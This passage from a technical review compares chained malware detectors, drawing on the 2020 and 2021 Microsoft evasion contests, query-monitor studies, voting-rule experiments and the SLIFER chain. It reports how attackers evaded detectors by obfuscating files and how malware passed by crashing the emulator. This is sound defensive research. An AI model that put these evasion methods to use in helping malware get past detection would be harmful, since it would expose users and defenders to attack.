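### Evasions and queries

SECRET published the number of successful evasions for each defence, and Quiring and colleagues published the percentages.

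| Defence | Type | Evasions | Share of working submissions that evaded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEberus | Any-alarm chain | 65 | 23% |
| SECRET's entry | One model made of many decision trees | 165 | 58% |
| Organisers' entry | EMBER trees | 270 | 94% |

Together the two sets of figures imply about 286 working submissions. The 23% is a share of submissions, not of the 50 malware samples, and attackers could submit several versions of the same sample. SECRET's two contestants, Ceschin and Botacin, got all 50 samples past PEberus.

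Those two must account for at least 50 of the 65 evasions, which leaves at most 15 for all the other attackers combined. PEberus was therefore very effective against most attackers but, in the end, useless against the best team. The 23% is an average of these two outcomes and doesn't describe either one well.

The chain made the winners work harder. Ceschin and Botacin report that their first approach got 36 samples past the EMBER trees, eight past their own model and none past PEberus. A second approach got all 50 past the EMBER trees but only 21 past PEberus. For the rest, they had to obfuscate the malware, disguising its content so that a detector could not recognise it by reading the file. They reached the maximum score by 6 September, a month after the attacks began, despite taking a break for other work.

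Obfuscation worked because all the parts of PEberus are static, meaning they examine a file without running it, and disguised content becomes recognisable only when the program runs. Until then, signatures have nothing to match. The monotonic model doesn't help much either, since its score can fall when an attacker hides suspicious content. The parts had different weaknesses against padding, but they were all weak against obfuscation, and adding more static detectors of the same kinds probably wouldn't have fixed that.

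Ceschin and Botacin used 741 queries for their 150 evasions across the three defences, which is just under five per evasion and about 15 per malware sample. They point out that so few queries might not trigger an alarm in an ordinary intrusion detection system. But the count leaves out the work they did in private. They had their own system for checking that altered files still ran. They also had copies of two of the three defences, because the EMBER trees were available to everyone and they had written the second defence themselves.

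This also skews the comparison between defences. The strongest attackers knew a great deal about both of PEberus's rivals and nothing about PEberus. Some of the gap between 65 and 165 evasions must reflect this, but the published totals don't show how much. They also don't show how PEberus would have fared against an attacker who knew its parts. The winners succeeded without that knowledge, which could only have helped them.

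The contest is still better evidence than most tests of chains, because the attackers had no stake in making the defence look good and the organisers checked that the altered malware worked. But only five people got past any of the defences, so the ranking depends heavily on who entered. If Ceschin and Botacin had not entered, PEberus might have finished with 15 evasions or fewer and looked almost unbeatable.

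The winners' samples were less successful against detectors the winners had not attacked. When CUJO AI sent ten of the original malware files to VirusTotal, 79% of the engines flagged them on average, compared with 62% for the winners' versions of the same files. If 62% of engines flag a file, five engines drawn at random will all miss it less than 1% of the time. A few commercial products would therefore probably have caught most of what PEberus missed, but they would have added false alarms, and an attacker who expected them would have prepared for them.

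### How much a query monitor can add

Monitoring is useful only if attackers have to test their files against the defender's own system. Microsoft gives this as a reason for running much of Defender's detection on its own servers, because attackers reveal what they are doing when they query a server, whereas they can test files against their own copy of an antivirus product in private. Even then, the defender sees little of the testing if attackers can experiment on a similar detector and submit only the most promising files.

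In the contest, the monitor had another advantage that it would not always have in practice. The chain recognised all 50 original samples, so once an attacker had submitted one, the monitor could compare altered versions with it. If the chain misses an original, the monitor does not store it and cannot make that comparison.

In *MalProtect*, Rashid and Such (2023) ran the broadest test of monitors on malware. They attacked six defences on lists of features from Android and Windows programs, first without a monitor and then with several different ones. The attacker saw only verdicts and could use many accounts. Without a monitor, the attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time on average. The best defence was a group of models under the any-alarm rule, which the paper calls veto voting. Attackers still evaded it up to about half the time, and more than 60% of the time when they also had the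 training data.

With a monitor from earlier research added, attackers still succeeded more than 60% of the time in most cases. These monitors mostly look for queries that are unusually similar to each other. Rashid and Such explain that attacks on image classifiers make many tiny changes, while attacks on malware detectors often replace whole features, so consecutive queries look less alike. Their own monitor, MalProtect, combines several signs of an attack, such as which features the recent queries share and how much they differ from normal files. It cut the peak success rate to about 18%, or 20% for attackers with the training data, and typically detected an attack within two to seven queries.

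Rashid and Such did not test PEberus's monitor, which compares files with known malware instead of looking for odd patterns across all queries. They also altered lists of features rather than working programs. Their results are a reason not to rely on similarity alone, but they don't show how many of the contest's samples PEberus's monitor stopped.

Work on image classifiers has found further problems. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that monitors which compare a new query with one earlier query at a time raise false alarms when harmless queries are similar, and that attackers can adjust the size of their changes to stay just outside the similarity limit. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that attackers can get around monitors that track each account separately by opening more accounts.

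### The 2021 contest

Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) announced another round for August and September 2021. More than 120 people registered, and six defences met the 1% limit. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* reports that attackers evaded the best defences less than 0.2% of the time, in almost 90,000 submissions.

PEberus's 23% and the 2021 figure measure different things, so the large gap between them doesn't establish a large advance. The 2020 figure counts only submissions that still worked as malware, whereas the 2021 figure appears to count every query. One team made 55,701 queries for 114 evasions, and hundreds of failed queries for each success make a defence look very strong by this measure.

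The defences look weaker when results are counted by malware sample. The top contestants each got between 25 and 32 of the 50 samples past all six defences. If the same altered version of a sample evaded all six, it would also have passed a chain that blocks a file when any of them raises an alarm. This was still an improvement on 2020, when the best team got all 50 samples past every defence. But the organisers had since banned a way of packaging malware that this team had relied on, so the improvement wasn't entirely due to the defences.

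The winning defence, entered by Ceschin and Botacin, was an improved version of their single model rather than a chain. They had removed features that attackers could easily manipulate, and the model allowed 162 evasions. The next two defences combined several detectors with a query monitor, and allowed 193 and 231. The other three allowed between 714 and 1,840. The gaps at the top are small, and the same two people won as attackers and defenders, so this evidence does not justify dismissing chains. It does suggest that well-chosen features can matter as much as extra detectors.

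Alejandro Mosquera's runner-up defence took some of its checks for tampered files from PEberus. *amsqr at MLSEC-2021* describes a sequence that starts with a query monitor, followed by the EMBER trees, the tampering checks, further models trained on other data or on one part of the file, and finally a randomised group of neural networks. The monitor compares only parts of a file that are hard to change without breaking the program. Because attackers had beaten every earlier defence, Mosquera aimed only to slow them down by forcing them to make more queries. The results only partly support this approach. The winning attackers needed 600 queries for 196 evasions across the six defences, while Mosquera himself needed 3,004 for 167.

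Third place went to kipple, which combines a main model for ordinary malware with others that specialise in particular kinds of evasive malware. Applebaum concludes in *Kipple* that this makes evasion significantly harder, "though not impossible". But kipple nearly failed because of false alarms. According to the *kipple* documentation, one specialised model flagged every benign file in Applebaum's own collection, because the tool that produced its training malware had used those same programs as templates. Under the any-alarm rule, that model would have blocked them all. Applebaum raised its threshold and gave the chain a list of known benign files to let through, but the list does not help harmless programs that are missing from it.

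## One alarm, a majority or all: three voting rules compared on the same files

Microsoft's contest pitted a chain against single models, so it could not show whether combining the same detectors in another way would have worked better. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested three detectors on the same files and counted the errors under the any-alarm, majority and unanimous-alarm rules. The any-alarm rule caught nearly all the malware, even after an attack program had altered it, but it also flagged 40 of 101 benign files. The researchers recommend the majority rule, which flagged only one benign file. Much of the success of both rules came from a detector whose database already contained the test files.

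### Three detectors that examine different things

Two of the detectors are machine-learning models. MalConv reads a file's raw bytes. The other model is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on each file, and it uses EMBER features. The third detector, ssdeep, cuts a file into pieces, computes a short code for each piece and joins the codes into a fingerprint. Files that share many pieces have similar fingerprints, so ssdeep can recognise a changed copy of a known file, which CloudAV's exact fingerprints could not do.

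A change that fools one of these detectors won't necessarily fool the others. It may remove the byte patterns that MalConv detects but leave most of the pieces that ssdeep hashes intact and barely shift the file-wide statistics that the forest uses. Changes that prevent an ssdeep match may also have little effect on those statistics.

Both models were weaker than those in Anderson and Roth's test. On 4,329 unaltered files, MalConv detected 80% of the malware and wrongly flagged 8% of the benign files, while the forest detected 77% and wrongly flagged 12%. One likely reason is that Salman and colleagues withheld the file headers from both models. They did this because neural networks tend to rely on headers instead of the code and data, and attackers can change headers easily. Without headers, the forest had only four groups of EMBER features and no information about imported functions. In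 EXE-Bench, by contrast, Ponte and colleagues found that trees using the full set of EMBER features were almost perfect at a false positive rate of 0.1%, at least on files from the same period as the training data.

### How well the samples transferred

Salman and colleagues made evasive samples with Malware Makeover, an attack program from 2021. The attack on MalConv was white-box, and the attacks on the forest and ssdeep were black-box. The researchers relied on the program's design to keep the malware working and did not report checking that the altered files still ran. The program could not process every file, so each attack has its own test set of 1,148 to 2,765 malicious files. The table gives the detection rates before and after alteration.

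| Samples made against | MalConv | Random forest | ssdeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 80% → 38% | 77% → 74% | 100% → 97% |
| Random forest | 84% → 84% | 60% → 46% | 100% → 96% |
| ssdeep | 81% → 81% | 85% → 75% | 100% → 17% |

The attack on MalConv reduced its detections by 1,158, but reduced the forest's by only 90 and ssdeep's by 81. The largest effect on a detector that the attacker had not targeted was the forest's ten-point drop on samples made to evade ssdeep. Salman and colleagues call that effect minimal, which seems to understate it.

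The table's entry for MalConv looks wrong. It lists 968 of 1,148 malicious files as detected both before and after the attack on the forest. But 606 of those files also appear in a later comparison, where the same alterations raised MalConv's detections from 459 to 541. For both results to be true, MalConv must have detected exactly 82 fewer of the other 542 files after the attack, so a copying error seems more likely. On the 606 files, at least, the alterations made to evade the forest did not help the attacker evade MalConv.

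Samples also transferred less evenly than the averages suggest. The attack on MalConv cut the forest's detection rate from 73% to 62% on those 606 files, but by only about one percentage point on the other 2,159 files in that test. The 606 are files that the attack program had managed to process against all three detectors, and the forest's verdict may be easier to change on such files. If so, attackers who can choose which malware to use would reduce detection by more than the overall drop from 77% to 74%.

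Salman and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to the detectors' different features, and cite earlier work in which samples transferred well between models that shared features. A more recent experiment in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate a random forest that used the same 30 features, then attacked the network. The forest misclassified up to 52.9% of the resulting samples. That figure includes files the forest would have misclassified without the attack (about 12%), and the researchers altered lists of feature values instead of working programs. Even if it were much lower, the figure would still be far above the few points that Salman and colleagues' forest lost to the attack on MalConv.

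Detectors that use the same features can still catch samples made to evade each other if their training differs enough. *Phantomware* (2026) describes a version of MalConv trained with data augmentation, which adds artificial variants to the training files. This version caught 1,886 of 1,961 samples (96%) made to evade ordinary MalConv, although both versions read raw bytes. Crawford and colleagues had found that two EMBER models gave much less protection against samples made to evade each other.

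### The rules on 707 common files

Salman and colleagues compared the rules on the 606 malicious and 101 benign files that the program had processed for all three attacks. They call the any-alarm rule "minority" and the unanimous-alarm rule "consensus". The false positive rates in the table are for unaltered benign files.

| Detector or rule | False positive rate | Original malware detected | Detected after attack on MalConv | Detected after attack on forest |
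|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv alone | 4.0% | 75.7% | 39.8% | 89.3% |
| Random forest alone | 36.6% | 72.8% | 61.9% | 61.1% |
| ssdeep alone | 0% | 100% | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Any-alarm | 39.6% | 100% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Majority | 1.0% | 94.4% | 76.4% | 94.7% |
| Unanimous-alarm | 0% | 54.1% | 23.8% | 53.3% |

The any-alarm rule flagged 40 benign files. The forest flagged 37 of them, MalConv flagged 4 and ssdeep flagged none. The forest and MalConv agreed on only one of these files, which was the majority rule's only false alarm. If the models' false alarms were independent, the any-alarm rule would flag 39 or 40 benign files on average, so the simple formula works well here.

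A chain that blocks 40% of harmless programs is unusable, but that rate is mostly due to the forest's performance on this subset. The forest flagged 37% of the 101 benign files, compared with 12% of all 1,564 in the full test set. The way the files were chosen may explain the difference. The program stopped working on a file once the target detector misclassified it, and a benign file that the forest already flagged would meet that condition at once. On all 1,564 files, the any-alarm rule would have flagged between 11.6% and 19.8%, depending on how much the two models' false alarms overlapped. Even the lower figure is more than ten times the limit in Microsoft's contest.

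The low false positive rates are also uncertain, because 101 files is a small sample. A rule that wrongly flags 3% of benign files would have about one chance in 20 of flagging none of the 101.

Salman and colleagues also altered the benign files to make them look malicious, and the any-alarm rule then flagged at least 95% of them after the attacks on the two models. Few people run harmless programs that someone has altered to look like malware, so the rate on unaltered files is the better measure of how often the rule would raise false alarms in practice.

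The table leaves out the samples made against ssdeep because the published figures for them contradict each other. All three detectors reportedly flagged 292 of these malicious files, but ssdeep flagged only 63 in total. If the figures for the single detectors are right, the unanimous-alarm rule caught at most 10% of the samples, not the reported 48%, and the any-alarm rule caught at least 76%, because MalConv alone caught that many. The 99.5% reported for the any-alarm rule is unreliable.

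### A database that already held the test files

Salman and colleagues filled ssdeep's database with the original test files, which explains its perfect score on them. The experiment therefore measures how well ssdeep recognises altered copies of known malware. This is useful because attackers often start from known malware, but it does not help with a program unlike anything in the database.

On the unaltered files, ssdeep alone did better than any of the three rules. On the altered malware, adding the two models to ssdeep under the any-alarm rule raised detections from 589 to 598 after the attack on MalConv, and from 591 to 605 after the attack on the forest. It also added 40 false alarms.

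The database also inflated the majority rule's results. ssdeep flagged every original malicious file and no original benign file. On these files, the majority rule therefore detected malware whenever either model flagged it, and raised a false alarm only when both models did.

The published counts are enough to work out what would have happened if ssdeep had matched none of the files and so raised no alarms.

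| Rule | Original malware detected, files in ssdeep's database | Original malware detected, no match in database | False positive rate in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-alarm | 100% | 94.4% | 39.6% |
| Majority | 94.4% | 54.1% | 1.0% |
| Unanimous-alarm | 54.1% | 0% | 0% |

Without an ssdeep match, the majority rule catches barely half of the malware, below the 75.7% that MalConv catches alone. Results on real malware collections would fall between the two columns, because much new malware resembles older samples. The combination of 94.4% detection and one false alarm depends on ssdeep matching every file.

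The any-alarm rule holds up much better because the two models missed mostly different files. MalConv missed 147 of the 606 and the forest missed 165, but only 34 got past both. If the misses were independent, we would expect about 40. After the attack on MalConv, between 134 and 143 files got past both models, compared with 139 expected under independence. Independence is therefore a good approximation here, even with one model under attack, although Littlewood and Strigini doubted such independence. This is probably the best evidence in the experiment for combining detectors that use different features.

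Adding the forest to MalConv under the any-alarm rule catches 113 more of the original malicious files but wrongly flags 36 more benign ones. At the same rates, a company that scans a million benign files and 1,000 malicious ones would get about 1,900 extra false alarms for each additional piece of malware caught. Attacking only MalConv also raised the share of malware that got past both models from 5.6% to between 22% and 24%.

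An attacker who knew that the chain included ssdeep could also attack it directly. Salman and colleagues consider ssdeep easy to evade, and their attack cut its detection rate to 17%. They did not attack the three detectors together, so the 98.7% and 99.8% were measured against attackers who prepared for only one detector.

### The case for majority voting

Salman and colleagues prefer the majority rule because it avoids most of the any-alarm rule's false alarms while still catching most of the malware. They argue that it works as long as an alteration does not fool most of the detectors. The attack on the forest supports this argument, since MalConv and ssdeep could outvote the forest and the majority rule still detected about 95% of the malware.

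After the attack on MalConv, however, the majority rule missed 143 malicious files, up from 34. Salman and colleagues blame this mostly on the forest, which did badly on these samples. That explanation is fair, but it also shows a weakness in the rule. Once an attacker has fooled one of three detectors, both of the others must raise an alarm, so one poor detector can let many malicious files through. The any-alarm rule missed only 8 of the same files.

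The researchers also submitted the 707 files to VirusTotal before and after alteration, and about 70 engines scanned each version. Markedly fewer engines flagged the malware after all three attacks, although none of the attacks had targeted those engines. But at least half of the engines still flagged nearly all the altered malware, which Salman and colleagues take as further support for majority voting.

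That check is less relevant to small chains than it looks. The malware came from SOREL-20M, a public collection labeled partly from antivirus vendors' detections, so many of the engines probably had signatures for the originals. A majority of 70 engines, some of which share technology, is also very different from two votes out of three. And an any-alarm rule would have caught at least as much malware with the same engines, so the only argument for a majority is that it reduces false alarms. Requiring a few alarms might be a better compromise for a large group of engines, as the results in *Maat* suggest for Android apps.

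### Whether heavy alteration gives malware away

Salman and colleagues have another argument for combining detectors. They expect an attacker who must fool several of them to change a file more, and they think a heavily changed file is easier to recognise as altered. To test the second idea, they trained models to distinguish altered files from originals, using both malicious and benign programs.

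In the first results, the kind of alteration evidently mattered more than the amount. A model made of decision trees spotted 99.8% of the files altered to fool MalConv and 99.3% of those altered to fool the forest, although most of these files differed from their originals by less than 10%. It wrongly flagged 0.5% and 2.2% of the originals, respectively. The attack on ssdeep used a different kind of alteration and changed the files much more, but the model spotted only 71% of them and wrongly flagged 30% of the originals.

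The researchers then compared files altered in the same way. From the samples made against ssdeep, they took the 20 that had changed most and the 20 that had changed least.

| Group | Altered files spotted | Originals wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 most altered | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 20 least altered | 11 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The model was almost perfect on the most altered files and no better than random guessing on the least altered. Forty altered files are too few to give precise rates, but the difference between the groups is large enough that it is probably not due to chance. For this kind of alteration, heavier changes seem easier to detect.

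Turning this into a defence is harder. The model was trained on the output of the same attack program that produced the test files, so it may not work as well against other attack programs. *Phantomware* raises the same doubt about EXE-scanner, a detector trained only on altered malware and meant to be chained with existing detectors. A model of this kind also detects whether a file has been altered, not whether it is malicious. Software companies disguise or compress some of their programs to protect them from copying, so an any-alarm chain that included such a model might block harmless software.

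Salman and colleagues also did not test whether fooling several detectors takes heavier changes to a file. They leave to future work an attack that defeats a majority of detectors with only small changes, although *MultiEvasion* (2022) had already described attacks on several detectors at once. The winners of the 2020 contest did have to obfuscate their last samples to get them past PEberus, but the detector's checks for tampering did not stop those samples.

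## SLIFER: the order of detectors, crashes and scanning time

Salman and colleagues ran all three of their detectors on every file before combining the verdicts. A chain in real use stops at the first alarm, must give a verdict even when a detector crashes, and keeps people waiting while it scans. In *SLIFER* (preprint 2024, journal article 2025), Ponte, Trizna and colleagues built such a chain from four detectors and measured its errors, crashes and delays. They conclude that the chain outperforms single detectors and adds negligible delay, but their measurements support the delay claim only for malicious files, and most of the gain in detection came from accepting more false alarms.

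### A file's path through the chain

SLIFER first compares a file with about 2,700 signatures from public collections. If none matches, MalConv reads the first megabyte of raw bytes. If MalConv doesn't flag the file, the trees score its EMBER features. A file that passes all of these goes to Nebula, which classifies it by its behavior.

SLIFER observes that behaviour with an emulator, Mandiant's *Speakeasy*, which runs a program in a model of Windows and writes a report of what the program did. This needs less computing power than a full virtual machine but fails more often. Nebula is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. It uses the report's entries on Windows function calls, files, network connections and the registry, where Windows keeps its settings (Trizna, Biggio and colleagues, *Nebula*, 2023). It processes only the first 512 fragments of this text.

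Under the any-alarm rule, the order of the stages affects only the scanning time. Ponte and colleagues say they sorted the stages from fastest to slowest, though in their measurements MalConv was slightly faster than the signatures. They put MalConv before the trees partly because it cannot crash. The trees need a program to extract features from each file, which fails on some files.

If a stage crashes, SLIFER passes the file to the next stage. If no stage flags the file as malicious, SLIFER treats it as benign, even if some stages failed to analyse it.

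### More malware caught, many more false alarms

The researchers tested SLIFER on two sets of files. The older set has about 5,000 malicious files from before 2018 and 3,446 benign ones. The 2022 set has 10,000 benign files and 17,500 malicious ones, split equally among seven types of malware. The table counts crashes as benign verdicts. It includes Quo.Vadis, a single model that uses static features and emulated behaviour.

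| Detector | Detection rate, older set | False positive rate, older set | Detection rate, 2022 set | False positive rate, 2022 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 15% | 0.52% | 34% | 0.89% |
| MalConv | 78% | 2.0% | 74% | 4.8% |
| Trees | 91% | 0.41% | 75% | 0.28% |
| Nebula | 23% | 2.3% | 41% | 0.78% |
| Quo.Vadis | 64% | 1.5% | 80% | 0.92% |
| SLIFER without Nebula | 94% | 2.5% | 88% | 5.8% |
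| SLIFER | 94% | 4.1% | 89% | 6.4% |

On the 2022 set, SLIFER caught 14 percentage points more malware than the trees but raised about 23 times as many false alarms. MalConv alone flagged 4.8% of the benign files, so it accounts for three quarters of SLIFER's false alarms.

The four stages rarely raised false alarms on the same files. Their false alarm rates on the 2022 set add up to 6.75%, close to SLIFER's 6.4%. However, they often missed the same malware. If their misses had been independent, SLIFER would have missed 2.5% of the malware, but it missed 11%. Chaining the detectors therefore combined nearly all their false alarms but caught much less additional malware than it would have if their misses had been independent.

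Ponte and colleagues judge the detectors largely by their F1 score, an average of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct. On the 2022 set, SLIFER scored 0.93 and the trees 0.85. But the score depends on the share of test files that are malicious, which was 64% here. If 1% were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, only about one in eight of SLIFER's alarms would be correct, and its F1 score would be about 0.22, compared with about 0.74 for the trees.

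A false positive rate of 6.4% is also far above the 0.1% limit that Joyce and colleagues mention. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021) say in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* that malware detection often requires a rate of 0.01% or less. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) considered one of their own detectors impractical because it flagged 8.8% of benign files.

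### Setting the thresholds together

In the first test, each model used a threshold chosen for it alone. Ponte and colleagues then tuned the three models' thresholds together. On half of the files, they tried every combination of 28 possible thresholds per model, almost 22,000 in all, and kept the one with the highest F1 score. They set the other half aside for testing.

| Model | Original threshold | Threshold after tuning |
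|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Trees | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Nebula | 0.97 | 0.70 |

Tuning raised the alarm threshold for MalConv and lowered it for the trees and Nebula. This makes sense, since MalConv had caused most of the false alarms. On the 2022 set, SLIFER's detection rate rose from 89% to 92% and its false positive rate fell from 6.4% to 6.1%. On the older set, the detection rate stayed at 94% but the false positive rate rose from 4.1% to 5.2%. The 2022 set supplied most of the files for tuning, so it had more influence on the result.

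To make the comparison fairer, Ponte and colleagues also loosened the single models' thresholds until each model had about the same false positive rate as SLIFER on the tuning files. This eliminated SLIFER's 14-point lead over the trees in detection. On the 2022 test files, the trees detected 95% of the malware with 7.1% false positives, while SLIFER detected 92% with 6.1%. They acknowledge that the trees did slightly better on detection.

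This does not prove that the trees are better than the chain, because a wider search might have found a better chain. The search never tried a threshold below 0.44 for the trees. The trees must have used a lower one when they ran alone, because they flagged 7.1% of the benign files, whereas SLIFER's first three stages together flagged only 4.7% with the trees at 0.44. Still, on ordinary malware, the experiment gives no good evidence that chaining the detectors beats lowering the threshold of the best one.

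The search was also likely to choose lenient thresholds, because more than 60% of the tuning files were malicious, so false alarms had little effect on the F1 score. A company using such a chain should tune it on files with a realistic share of malware, or set a limit on false positives and then maximise detection within it.

Signatures either match or don't, so tuning cannot reduce their false alarms. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* that a similar collection of 2,700 signatures kept a chain's false positive rate from falling below about 0.9%. Some of the flagged files were unwanted programs that probably should not have counted as benign, but others were legitimate installers. In their 2026 experiments, Ponte and colleagues dropped every signature that had flagged a benign training file. The remaining 236 raised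 almost no false alarms on new files.

### How much emulation adds

Nebula added little to the three static stages. On the 2022 set, it raised SLIFER's detection rate from 88% to 89% and its false positive rate from 5.8% to 6.4%. On the older set, it raised false positives from 2.5% to 4.1% with no visible gain in detection.

Nearly all the benefit of adding Nebula came from keyloggers, which record what a person types. SLIFER detected 43% of them without Nebula and 52% with it. Even with Nebula, keyloggers made up almost two thirds of the malware that got past the chain, although they were only a seventh of the malware in the set. The four detectors examine quite different things, yet they all missed many of the same keyloggers.

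Nebula's results when used alone were a poor guide to its value in last place, where it receives only the malware that the earlier detectors missed. Alone, it detected 41% of the malware in the 2022 set. Of the malware that had passed the first three stages, it detected only about 13%, going by the results for each type.

Those include benign files that are hard to tell from malware. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) examined behaviour recorded on users' computers, using data only from programs that static analysis could not classify. These included updates for Microsoft's antivirus software. A behavioural model scored a random malicious program above a random benign one 87.5% of the time, but only 62.6% of the time when the benign program was one of these updates.

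Other studies have reached different conclusions about how much dynamic analysis can add. Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) found in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* that models using static features were more accurate than models using dynamic ones, and that combining both made it slightly harder to distinguish malware from benign programs. Saul and colleagues had better results with Trident, which mostly uses majority vote to combine decision trees, behavioural rules written by a large language model, and that model's reading of the behaviour reports. Over a year of newer files, Trident detected 96.4% of malware on average with 0.03% false positives, while the trees alone detected 93.6% with 0.10%. The trees got worse as malware changed, but the behavioural rules continued to work well.

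Trident's results suggest that SLIFER's last stage was weak partly because of the particular model and emulator it used. But Saul and colleagues tested only files for which they could get behaviour reports, which excluded almost half of the benign files in the original collection. The malware their rules missed usually had short reports, sometimes because the program had crashed.

### What to do with files that crash the analysis

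Crashes were SLIFER's biggest practical problem. When Nebula ran alone, the analysis failed on 39% of the older set and 45% of the 2022 set. Feature extraction for the trees also failed on about 12% of the benign files in the older set, but on almost none in the 2022 set.

Researchers often leave such files out of their tests, but a product has to either allow or block them. The table shows how SLIFER's results at the original thresholds depend on that choice.

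| Files that SLIFER could not fully analyse | Detection rate, older set | False positive rate, older set | Detection rate, 2022 set | False positive rate, 2022 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as benign | 94% | 4.1% | 89% | 6.4% |
| Counted as malicious | 97% | 38% | 96% | 26% |

Blocking every file that crashes the analysis would block more than a quarter of benign programs, making the chain unusable. Stopping at the first detection makes this worse, because most benign files reach the emulator while most malware is caught earlier. Ponte and colleagues therefore prefer to count crashes as benign.

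The drawback of counting crashes as benign is that malware can pass by crashing the analysis, without fooling Nebula. In the 2022 set, about 7 of every 100 malicious files got through this way, and they made up more than half of the malware that reached the last stage. SLIFER detected 83% of droppers, which install other malware, when crashes counted as benign and 99% when they counted as malicious, so almost every dropper it missed had crashed the analysis. None of these files came from an attack on SLIFER. Ponte and colleagues warn that counting crashes as benign could be harmful in practice.

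They suggest giving these files to a group of models that read raw bytes and cannot crash, and letting a file through only if the group is certain enough that it is benign. They did not test this idea, and it would need better models than MalConv, which had already passed all of these files. Their 2026 experiments left out files that caused crashes, which makes detectors easier to compare, but a product would still have to handle such files.

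A full virtual machine might crash less often than an emulator. But Saul and colleagues note that testing a file in a virtual machine can take five minutes or more, so they expect other tools to handle the easy files first.

### Seconds per file

Ponte and colleagues timed malicious and benign files separately.

| Detector | Mean time, malware | Mean time, benign files |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 0.029 s | 0.065 s |
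| MalConv | 0.009 s | 0.007 s |
| Trees | 0.15 s | 0.22 s |
| Nebula, including emulation | 2.4 s | 3.0 s |
| Quo.Vadis, including emulation | 2.2 s | 6.0 s |
| SLIFER without Nebula | 0.11 s | 0.34 s |
| SLIFER | 0.20 s | 6.3 s |

On malware, SLIFER's first three stages were faster than the trees alone, because the signatures and MalConv stopped most files before the slow feature extraction. Even with emulation, a malware file took 0.20 seconds on average. A benign file took about 30 times as long, nearly all of it spent on emulation.

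The times for the separate stages add up to 3.3 seconds for a benign file, about half of what SLIFER took. Times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 seconds for SLIFER on benign files, so a few very slow programs may explain much of the difference. Quo.Vadis also emulates every file and took 6.0 seconds, which suggests that SLIFER's time is realistic for this emulator.

Tuning the thresholds slightly slowed scans of both malware and benign files. MalConv stopped less malware, so more of it went on to the trees, and the average scan time for malware rose to 0.23 seconds. The early stages also raised fewer false alarms, so more benign files went on to the later stages, and their average rose to 6.6 seconds.

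How long users wait depends on the mix of files. If 99% are benign, the time formula for chains gives an average of 0.99 × 6.3 + 0.01 × 0.20, or about 6.2 seconds per file, for SLIFER, compared with 0.22 seconds for the trees. The next table also applies the error rates from the 2022 set, at the original thresholds, to 10,000 files with this mix.

| Detector | Malware caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 benign files | Mean time per file |
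|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 75 | 28 | 0.22 s |
| SLIFER without Nebula | 88 | 574 | 0.34 s |
| SLIFER, crashes counted as benign | 89 | 634 | 6.2 s |
| SLIFER, crashes counted as malicious | 96 | 2,574 | about 6.2 s |

Adding Nebula therefore catches about one more malicious file, raises about 60 more false alarms and takes more than 16 extra hours of computing. Scanning a million files one at a time on one machine would take 72 days with SLIFER and two and a half days with the trees.

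The assumption that 99% of files are benign is reasonable and may be too low. *AI ATAC 1* (2023), a test of commercial detectors, assumes 1.16 malicious files per 100 in its cost model. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022) reports a month of data from one antivirus vendor, whose customers' computers held 686.5 million different files. The vendor's engine flagged 1.9 million of them, or fewer than 0.3%.

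Ponte and colleagues call SLIFER's overhead "negligible" compared with static or dynamic analysis alone. That is fair for malware, and SLIFER took only slightly longer on benign files than Quo.Vadis did. But on realistic traffic, SLIFER is about 28 times slower than the trees. In later work from 2026, Ponte and colleagues found that a similar chain took at least four seconds per file on average, on a test set in which only about half the files were benign. They called such a delay "likely to be unacceptable" in production.

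Storing verdicts, as CloudAV did, would not shorten the wait for a new program, when a user is most likely to notice a delay.

### Malware altered to fool the trees

The case for SLIFER is stronger when attackers alter malware to evade detection. Ponte and colleagues took 1,000 malicious files that the trees had detected in the 2022 set and ran a black-box attack on the trees. The attacker knew the chain contained the trees but didn't try to fool the other stages. The attack got 388 altered files past the trees. SLIFER had detected all 388 originals and still caught 86% of the altered versions.

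About 54 samples, or 14%, passed the whole chain. Roughly half of them got through because the last stage crashed, and Nebula classified the rest as benign. The attack probably did not cause most of the crashes, because when Nebula ran alone, the analysis crashed on about 35% of the originals and 34% of the altered files. Before the attack, these crashes made no difference because the trees caught the files.

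A second version of the attack got 469 files past the trees, and 13% of those passed SLIFER. The researchers also repeated both tests with one stage removed. The table gives the share of altered files detected, with crashes counted as benign.

| Attack and thresholds | SLIFER | Without Nebula | Without signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack, original thresholds | 86% | 76% | 71% |
| Second attack, original thresholds | 87% | 80% | 77% |
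| First attack, tuned thresholds | 88% | 81% | 79% |
| Second attack, tuned thresholds | 89% | 80% | 81% |

In three of the four tests, removing the signatures did more damage than removing Nebula. This surprised the researchers, who had expected dynamic analysis to be the main protection, since altering a file's contents should not change what the program does. Nebula's own detection rate barely fell, from 47% before the first attack to 45% after it, but it was not very high to begin with.

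Ponte and colleagues emphasise that the attack left traces in some altered files that happened to match signatures. In the first attack, 20 files matched a signature only after the alteration. But removing the signatures let about 58 more files through, so these traces explain at most about a third of the signatures' benefit. In the second attack, the altered files matched no new signatures. Most of the protection must have come from signatures that matched the malware both before and after the alteration. In a few cases, the alteration stopped a signature from matching.

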